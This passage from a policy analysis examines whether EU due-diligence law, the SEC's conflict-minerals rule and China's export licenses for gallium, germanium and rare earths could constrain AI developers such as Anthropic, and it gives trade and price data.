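| Upper limit on fines | At least 5% of worldwide revenue | 3% of worldwide revenue |
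| First companies must comply | July 2027 | July 2029 |

Microsoft and Alphabet are large enough to remain covered. The directive applies to companies that sell services as well as products, so it could also reach a developer that only rents its servers, if its European revenue is high enough. The developer would have to assess risks to people and the environment along its supply chain and deal with the most serious risks first. Those risks would not include what its models might do.

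Two older EU laws are narrower. A regulation in force since 2021 makes importers of tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold check their sources, but it covers ores and metals, not servers that contain them. Another law will require similar checks on the cobalt, lithium, nickel and graphite in batteries. In 2025 the EU postponed that duty by two years, to August 2027.

### Would Section 1502 cover Anthropic?

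Anthropic filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. The conflict-minerals rule applies only to companies that file reports with the SEC, as public companies must. The company must also make a product that needs one of the four metals, or hire someone to make it. That condition is harder for Anthropic to meet, because it sells access to software that runs mostly on other companies' servers.

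If Anthropic designed its own chip and paid a factory to produce it, it would have real influence over the manufacturing, and the chip would certainly contain tantalum. But the SEC's staff have said that they do not regard "equipment used to provide services" as a product, according to JD Supra's *SEC Issues Guidance on Conflict Minerals*. Hunton's *SEC Provides Guidance on Dodd-Frank Conflict Minerals Rule* gives airlines and cruise lines as examples of companies whose equipment is exempt for this reason. Anthropic also sells a service, so it would probably have nothing to report as long as it kept the chips in data centers that served its own customers.

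Selling the chips, or a device with Claude built in, would change this. OpenAI announced in 2025 that it was developing consumer devices, and the rule would cover those devices if OpenAI also reported to the SEC. Alphabet and Microsoft already file because they sell phones, computers and other hardware. A developer can therefore be covered for the devices it sells but not for the servers it uses to train its models.

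Even if the rule did apply to Anthropic, its first report would not be due until the spring of 2029. A newly listed company's first report covers the first calendar year that begins at least eight months after its registration takes effect, according to the National Law Review. For Anthropic, that year would be 2028.

The exemption for service equipment is only the staff's interpretation, and the SEC could change it, though this is unlikely under its current chairman, Paul Atkins. When proposing to repeal a separate rule on climate reporting, he argued in *Statement by Chair Atkins on Proposing Release for Rescission of Climate-Related Disclosure* (2026) that disclosure duties should not have "the practical effect of dictating corporate behavior." Section 1502 was intended largely to change corporate behavior. A report from Anthropic might also tell the public little, since the company would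 have to ask cloud companies and chip designers that already struggle to trace the same metals.

### Pressure from the wrong end

Section 1502 relies on the power of buyers over suppliers. An electronics company can threaten to stop buying from a smelter unless it passes an audit, and many smelters have complied. Governing an AI developer through minerals would require suppliers to have power over buyers. The developer is the last customer in the chain, so even a perfectly enforced rule would change how companies mine and refine tantalum, but not how the developer trains models.

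No miner or smelter in this chain can single out a developer either. To withhold tantalum from Anthropic, a smelter would have to stop selling to capacitor makers that supply the whole electronics industry. Those capacitor makers could buy from smelters that use Australian or Brazilian ore, and ceramic capacitors could replace tantalum ones in many circuits.

These methods are also slow compared with a training cycle. Companies filed their first reports almost four years after Congress passed the law, and the cobalt miners waited more than four years to learn that they had sued under the wrong statute. If a stricter rule interrupted the supply of metals for AI hardware, the president could ask for a waiver on national security grounds, an argument the two Republicans have already made to him.

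## China's export licenses for gallium, germanium and rare earths

China's government controls exports from almost all the refineries for some metals, whereas a single smelter has little power over an AI developer. Since 2023 it has required export licenses for gallium, germanium and a growing list of rare earths, and for most of 2025 it banned sales of gallium and germanium to the United States. The rare-earth controls stopped some car factories and helped China win concessions on tariffs and chips. They are not known to have delayed an AI chip or a data center.

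### Why refining is the chokepoint

China now makes 99 percent of the world's new gallium, according to the US Geological Survey (USGS) summary *Gallium* (Schnebele, 2026). The metal is not especially scarce. Bauxite, the ore of aluminum, contains about 50 grams of gallium per ton, and the world's bauxite holds more than a million tons of it. Refineries that process bauxite for aluminum can also extract the gallium if they install the equipment. Many Chinese refineries have done so, while Kazakhstan, Hungary and Germany stopped producing gallium between 2013 and 2016.

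Germanium comes mainly from zinc ores and some kinds of coal. Tolcin (2026), in *Germanium*, names China as the leading producer but gives no percentage, because most producers do not publish their output.

The 17 rare earths usually occur together and are so chemically similar that refiners need long sequences of chemical baths to separate them. The United States mined 51,000 tons in 2025, second to China's 270,000, but made only 8,900 tons of refined compounds and metals (Johnston (2026), in *Rare Earths*). The International Energy Agency (IEA) reports in *New projects, partnerships and policies are needed to address supply chain risks* that China mines about 60 percent and refines more than 90 percent of the rare earths used in magnets, and makes almost 95 percent of the magnets. A new mine outside China is therefore of little use if only a Chinese refinery can take its ore.

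| Material | Uses in AI hardware and the industries behind it |
|---|---|
| Gallium | Lasers in the optical links between servers; efficient power converters |
| Germanium | The glass core of optical fiber; a gas for making some kinds of transistor |
| Neodymium, praseodymium, dysprosium, terbium | Magnets in hard drives, cooling fans and the motors of chipmaking machines |
| Yttrium | Heat-resistant coatings in gas turbines; linings that protect the inside of etching machines |
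| Scandium | Radio chips for 5G phones; some chip processing and packaging |

The AI chips themselves are mostly silicon, so these materials matter more for the equipment around the chips and the machines that make them.

### From licenses to a truce

To export a controlled material, a Chinese company applies to the Ministry of Commerce and names the foreign buyer, the final user and the purpose. The ministry has up to 45 working days to decide. Licensing lets China refuse exports and gives it detailed information about foreign supply chains, the combination of denial and surveillance that Farrell and Newman described.

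China extended the system in stages:

- **August 2023:** licenses for gallium and germanium. Later that year China also banned exports of rare-earth processing technology.
- **December 2024:** a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, announced a day after Washington tightened its chip controls. The same notice banned exports of goods with military uses to the US military.
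- **April 2025:** licenses for seven rare earths, including dysprosium, terbium, yttrium and scandium, in response to President Trump's tariffs. These applied to buyers in every country.
- **October 2025:** controls on five more rare earths, and for the first time on some goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths.

The October rules resembled the American rule on foreign-made chips. A foreign company would have needed a Chinese license to export certain products, such as magnets, if controlled Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of their value. The ministry would also have reviewed case by case any application involving logic chips at 14 nanometers or below (almost every AI chip is well below this), advanced memory chips, the machines that make these chips, or research on AI with potential military uses.

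Most of this never took effect. Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea at the end of October 2025, and China then suspended the October rules until November 10, 2026, and the ban on gallium and germanium until November 27. The April licensing continued. The US government said that China would issue general licenses that "effectively" removed the April controls, but Johnston (2026) notes in *Yttrium* that the controls were still in effect in December 2025 and that only selected exporters had received general licenses.

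China extended both suspensions by about two months shortly before they were due to expire. On November 9, 2026, it extended the pause on the October rules until January 10, 2027, while trade talks continued (AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026)). On November 24, it extended the pause for gallium and germanium until January 27, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). The ban on sales to the US military remains in force (Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026)).

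### What happened to trade and prices

| Shipments | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germanium metal from China to all countries, January–September | 36,656 kg (2023) | 7,520 kg (2025) | −79% |
| Controlled rare-earth compounds and metals from China to the US, May–February | 792 tons (2024–25) | 56 tons (2025–26) | −93% |
| Rare-earth magnets from China to the US, August | About 590 tons (2025) | 512 tons (2026) | −13% |
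| Gallium metal into the US from all countries, full year | 11,000 kg (2024) | 25,000 kg (2025) | +127% |

The rare-earth figures come from *China's Global Exports of Rare Earth Elements and Rare Earth Permanent Magnets* (2026) by Silverado, a Washington think tank, and the magnet figures come from MiningMX's *China rare earth exports to US fall ahead of summit* (2026). Silverado describes a Chinese strategy of withholding refined metals while still selling finished magnets. This probably suits China, because foreign factories that buy Chinese magnets can keep running while foreign magnet makers run short of raw material.

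The gallium figure is surprising because the Chinese ban was in force for most of 2025. American buyers must have found other sellers, and some of the metal may have been Chinese gallium resold by other countries, although the ban forbade that too. The quantities are small enough for a determined buyer to find. The year's imports cost about $15 million, less than half of what Anthropic pays SpaceX for one day of computing.

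Prices rose sharply outside China. In Europe, germanium metal averaged $1,392 per kilogram in 2023 and reached $5,380 in October 2025. The gap between prices inside and outside China is widest for yttrium. In November 2026, high-purity yttrium oxide cost about $1,650 per kilogram in North America and about $9 in China, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Can price floors fund rare earth projects beyond China?* (2026).

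Even so, the main danger for most buyers is losing supply, rather than higher prices. The IEA calculates in its *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* (2026) that tripling the price of rare earths would add just 0.1 percent to the cost of a car, but a factory stops when it cannot get magnets at all. This fits Akimitsu's conclusion about gallium.

This happened to the car industry within weeks of the April 2025 controls. Some factories cut production and others closed temporarily, according to an IEA text republished by Electric Energy Online (2026). Aerospace suppliers had trouble later. Taipei Times (2026) reported in February that two North American companies that use yttrium to coat engine parts had paused production. China sent the United States 17 tons of yttrium products in the eight months after the controls began, down from 333 tons in the eight months before.

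### Did the controls delay any AI hardware?

There is no public case of a mineral shortage delaying an AI chip or a data center. Taipei Times reported that, as of February 2026, the shortages had not yet affected chip production. In September, chipmakers in the United States and Britain said they could still get enough material, though with more paperwork and at higher prices (Pao 2026, *US, Japan race to secure chip-grade minerals as China curbs exports*). Sightline Climate did not list minerals among its reasons for data center delays.

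Companies do not always announce shortages, so some small delays may have gone unreported. US chipmakers waited longer for scandium licenses in early 2026, and Dylan Patel, who runs the research firm SemiAnalysis, said stockpiles would probably last months rather than years. Patel was mainly worried about 5G radio chips, which are not AI chips. One US official nevertheless believed China was deliberately targeting the semiconductor industry.

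The risk may now be greater in Asia. Japanese officials and traders warned in October 2026 that a shortage of yttrium could disrupt chip production within months, according to EconoTimes' *China Defends Japan Export Curbs Amid Yttrium Shortage Warning* (2026). Japan supplies many of the machines and chemicals TSMC needs. Tom's Hardware's *China strategically slows exports of critical materials used in semiconductor fabrication* reports that China has also slowed exports of germanium and quartz to Taiwan.

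Limits on yttrium exports could also affect AI developers' electricity supply, because gas turbines like xAI's need yttrium coatings. But jet engine makers need the same coatings and had not lost production by February, so turbine makers probably had not either.

### What China got in return

The United States and China reached their first bargain in Geneva in May 2025, agreeing to suspend most of their new tariffs for 90 days. China was then slow to issue export licenses, and Trump accused it of breaking the agreement (CSIS's *Trump Strikes a Deal to Restore Rare Earths Access*). Talks resumed in June. In early July the United States lifted new restrictions on selling chip design software to China, and later that month it agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 chip there again. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the H20 was part of the deal on magnets.

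Under the November 2025 truce, the United States halved a 20 percent tariff it had imposed over fentanyl. It also suspended for a year a rule that extended its export blacklist to companies at least half owned by those already on it.

The blacklist rule is the best evidence that mineral controls worked. The United States issued it on September 29, 2025, China announced its October controls ten days later, and Washington suspended the rule within six weeks. The H20 decision is harder to attribute to the mineral controls because Nvidia had also lobbied for it.

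However, the threat did not prevent all new chip controls. The US rule on renting chips to Chinese companies took effect on November 19, 2026. China extended its gallium suspension five days later anyway, but only by two months, which left it the option of responding in January.

China has had less success with Japan. It began holding back minerals in late 2025 after Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's remarks about Taiwan (The Straits Times' *Xi pressures Takaichi by throttling key China mineral exports to Japan* (2026)). Almost a year later the curbs were still in place, and Japan was asking the United States to help get them eased. A government may find it easier to give up a tariff than to take back a statement about its own security.

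China's demands concerned tariffs, export controls and Taiwan. Its October provision on military AI came closest to addressing the conduct of AI developers. Under that provision, officials would have asked what an AI system was for, but not whether its developer had tested it.

### New refineries, stockpiles and recycling

Gallium should be the easiest of these materials to get from outside China. American manufacturers use about 19 tons a year. In August 2026 the US Defense Department announced $174 million for a plant at an Australian alumina refinery. The plant would produce 100 tons a year, about five times US use. Another project, in Louisiana, has a target of 50 tons.

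Gallium plants outside China can struggle to stay in business. Production costs over 20 percent more in the United States than in China, and one economist warned that "the market is so small it would crash" if several plants opened, according to AlCircle's *US gallium strategy*. Chinese refineries can make 1,600 tons a year but produced only about 900 in 2025, so they could flood the market. A plant outside China therefore needs a government or a loyal customer willing to pay more than the Chinese price.

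Rare earths will take longer. Gleason (2026), in *Analysis-China's rare earths dominance to overshadow Trump's talks with Xi*, reports from industry data that US output of the two most widely used rare earths has more than tripled since the start of 2025 but meets only 42 percent of demand. In five years the US would still import nearly a quarter of what it needs, and it will depend on China well into the 2030s.

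To help pay for this, the Defense Department has guaranteed the mining company MP Materials a ten-year minimum price of $110 per kilogram for neodymium and praseodymium. The average market price in 2025 was $69. But MP's California ore contains very little yttrium, and the United States has no fully commercial plant that can separate or refine yttrium. China's ban on exporting processing technology makes such plants harder to build.

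A stockpile can help sooner. At 2025 import prices, a year's supply of gallium for all American manufacturers would cost about $11 million. They held only 3,400 kilograms at the end of 2025, enough for about nine weeks. This is partly because China's licensing rules required each shipment to have a committed user, which made it hard to rebuild stocks abroad (USGS's *Gallium* (2025)). The US government announced a national stockpile, Project Vault, in early 2026, but it must buy from the same tight market.

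Recycling adds less. Factories already recover gallium from their own waste, but nobody in the United States recovers it from discarded products, and yttrium recycling is insignificant. Manufacturers can also switch materials, such as by replacing gallium arsenide with indium phosphide in some lasers, but indium is also under export restrictions, according to Enlit.

### Does each use weaken the lever?

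One argument is that China weakens its position every time it uses these controls. When supplies run short, prices rise, governments subsidize refineries, and buyers learn not to depend on one country. The Australian gallium plant and the guaranteed price for MP Materials both followed Chinese restrictions.

Japan's experience supports the argument, but the process is slow. China held back rare earths in 2010 during a dispute over islands. Japan then invested in the Australian producer Lynas and reduced the Chinese share of its rare-earth imports from about 90 percent to about 60 percent. Fifteen years after the dispute, China could still hurt Japanese manufacturers by withholding the heavier rare earths, such as dysprosium and yttrium.

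Investors do not seem convinced that the shortages will last. Worldwide investment in critical minerals fell by 9 percent in 2025, when the controls were most severe, though rare-earth refining outside China grew from a small base (BOFIT's *China retains dominance of critical raw material production* (2026)). A truce makes a new refinery riskier, because cheap Chinese supply could return before it opens. Alternating restrictions with suspensions can therefore slow China's competitors, whether or not China intends it. China will probably lose control of gallium first, while its control of the heavier rare earths could last through many generations of AI models.

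### Could a license require safety tests?

China can use export licenses to treat countries and uses differently, as it has with Japan and the US military. But singling out one AI developer would be about as hard for China as for a tantalum smelter, because the yttrium goes into machines at TSMC, which makes chips for nearly every developer. Refusing a license would affect all of these developers, and only after stocks ran out. Rare-earth licensing has been in place for more than a year and a half, longer than a training cycle, without visibly interrupting AI chip production.

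China already asks export license applicants how the minerals will be used, so in theory it could also ask whether an AI developer tests its models. The refinery applying for the license would have no way to know, and China would need inspectors inside American companies to check. The US government cannot override a Chinese refusal, but it can bargain, and it would almost certainly rather make concessions on tariffs than let a rival government inspect OpenAI.
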